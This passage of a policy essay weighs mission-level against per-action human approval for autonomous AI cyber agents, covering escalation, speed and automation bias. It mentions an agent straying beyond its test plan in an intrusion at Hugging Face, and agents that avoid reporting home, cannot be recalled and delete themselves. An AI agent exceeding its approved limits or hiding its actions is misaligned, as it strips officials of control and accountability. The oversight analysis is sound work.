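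| Over ten days (invented numbers) | Every action approved singly | One bounded mission approved |
|---|---|---|
| Actions proposed | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Decisions by officials | 2,000 | 41 |
| Officials' reviewing time | 200 hours | 13 hours |
| Wait before the first action | 6 minutes | 27 hours |
| Wait before a later action | At least 6 minutes | None for 98 per cent of them |

Approving the mission as a whole takes about a fifteenth of the time needed to approve each action separately. The operation starts later, which would matter if the target were likely to disappear within a day, but then runs much faster. This saves time because reviewers examine most actions only in outline. Thirteen hours spread over 2,000 actions is about 23 seconds each.

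The comparison also shows why senior officials cannot keep approving single actions. A defence secretary does not have 20 hours a day for one agent, so he would have to delegate this to subordinates, and the approval threshold would fall again. He could approve a bounded mission himself. A restriction meant to involve senior people should therefore require their approval for missions, and perhaps for the few actions that go outside the limits.

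The 13-hour figure holds only if the agent, or something watching it, recognises the limits and refers the 40 doubtful actions. An agent that strayed as often as Astra did with its safeguards off in the British test might refer none of them. The figure also depends on the mission staying small. If the plan covered a whole country for 100 days, the same three hours of reading would have to cover 20,000 actions.

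### Whether senior approval would prevent escalation

The best argument for requiring senior approval for these missions is that an agent could start a war. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, include automated responses to cyber attacks among the ways governments might effectively delegate the decision to go to war to a machine. An agent that traces an attack to the wrong country and retaliates could provoke a response before any minister has heard of the first attack. The government it hits may not be able to tell whether the agent made a mistake or was ordered to attack. A senior official can consider what else is happening between the two countries, which an operator watching one network usually can't.

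Approval protects better against a reckless plan than against an agent that departs from a sensible one. No senior official approved the intrusion at Hugging Face, and approval of the test plan would not have stopped it. To prevent accidents, someone has to be able to stop the agent during the mission. An agent that avoids sending signals home may be impossible to recall, in which case the official has to set every important limit before the mission starts. Senior approval is therefore more valuable for a stealthy agent than for one under constant watch, but it is also more likely to rest on a bad forecast.

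The danger of escalation also varies with the target. An attack on another state's power grid could lead to war, while disabling a criminal group's server usually would not, unless the criminals also worked for a government. This is a reason to base the level of approval on an operation's effect or target rather than treat every autonomous operation alike.

### The cost in speed

Officials who want fewer approvals cite the speed of attacks. According to ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks*, Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, who commands the air force's cyber forces, said in August that AI agents now compress months or years of preparation into "minutes and seconds". Brian Hermann of the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's network, argues that its defences cannot always wait for a person. MeriTalk's *DISA Cyber Chief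 Sees AI Taking Over Up to 80%* reports that he expects people to approve AI-written defensive rules at first and later to let some take effect automatically.

Both men were talking mainly about defending American networks. An agent that blocks an intruder on those networks has to act at once, and a mistake mostly harms its own side. An attack abroad usually follows a period of preparation, which AI also shortens. According to Ceder, Eubank said that an agent could finish in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. If an agent saves that much time, waiting a day for a senior official to read the plan gives up little of it.

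The argument from speed is more convincing when a target may disappear within hours, or when an enemy is already attacking and defenders can respond effectively only inside the enemy's network. Officials could approve missions for such cases in advance, with strict limits on targets and effects. Oktenli would also make the agent pause before a high-stakes action and abort if permission did not arrive in time. Some attacks would then fail because nobody answered. Whether that is acceptable depends on the target, since losing access to a criminal's server is much less serious than failing to stop an attack on a hospital.

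Hermann does not think the Pentagon is ready to let AI make even defensive decisions by itself on a large scale. He worries that an adversary could hijack the agents or corrupt their data. That adversary would also benefit from the agents' speed, because the damage would spread before anyone noticed.

### When approval becomes a formality

A senior official may approve every request, as Rumsfeld apparently did with air strikes in 2003. AI makes this more likely. Erskine and Miller describe "automation bias", people's tendency to trust and follow what a computer produces, and they think it grows when a system seems to reason like a person. If AI writes both a fluent plan and a reassuring risk estimate, the official may have little basis for disagreeing. Oktenli warns that if people review at human speed while the agent acts at machine speed, supervision becomes a formality that "the enemy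 can plan around".

Approving missions avoids some of this, because an official can think seriously about one plan but not about 200 actions a day. But it also gives staff a reason to write vague plans. If the approved mission were to "disrupt hostile infrastructure", its planners would rarely have to ask for approval again, and a busy minister might not ask what it excluded.

An official who approves a mission becomes responsible for it, even if the approval changes nothing in the plan. Erskine and Miller worry that leaders will treat an AI system as though it could bear the blame for a decision, and naming an approver makes that harder. An official who expects to answer for a mission may also ask for tighter limits before signing. But officials can be held responsible only if someone can find out later what the agent did, and an agent that reports little and deletes itself may leave no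 record. A rule could require a complete log, stored where the agent cannot change it. Inspectors could then compare the agent's actions with the approved plan and count how many plans the official had changed or refused.
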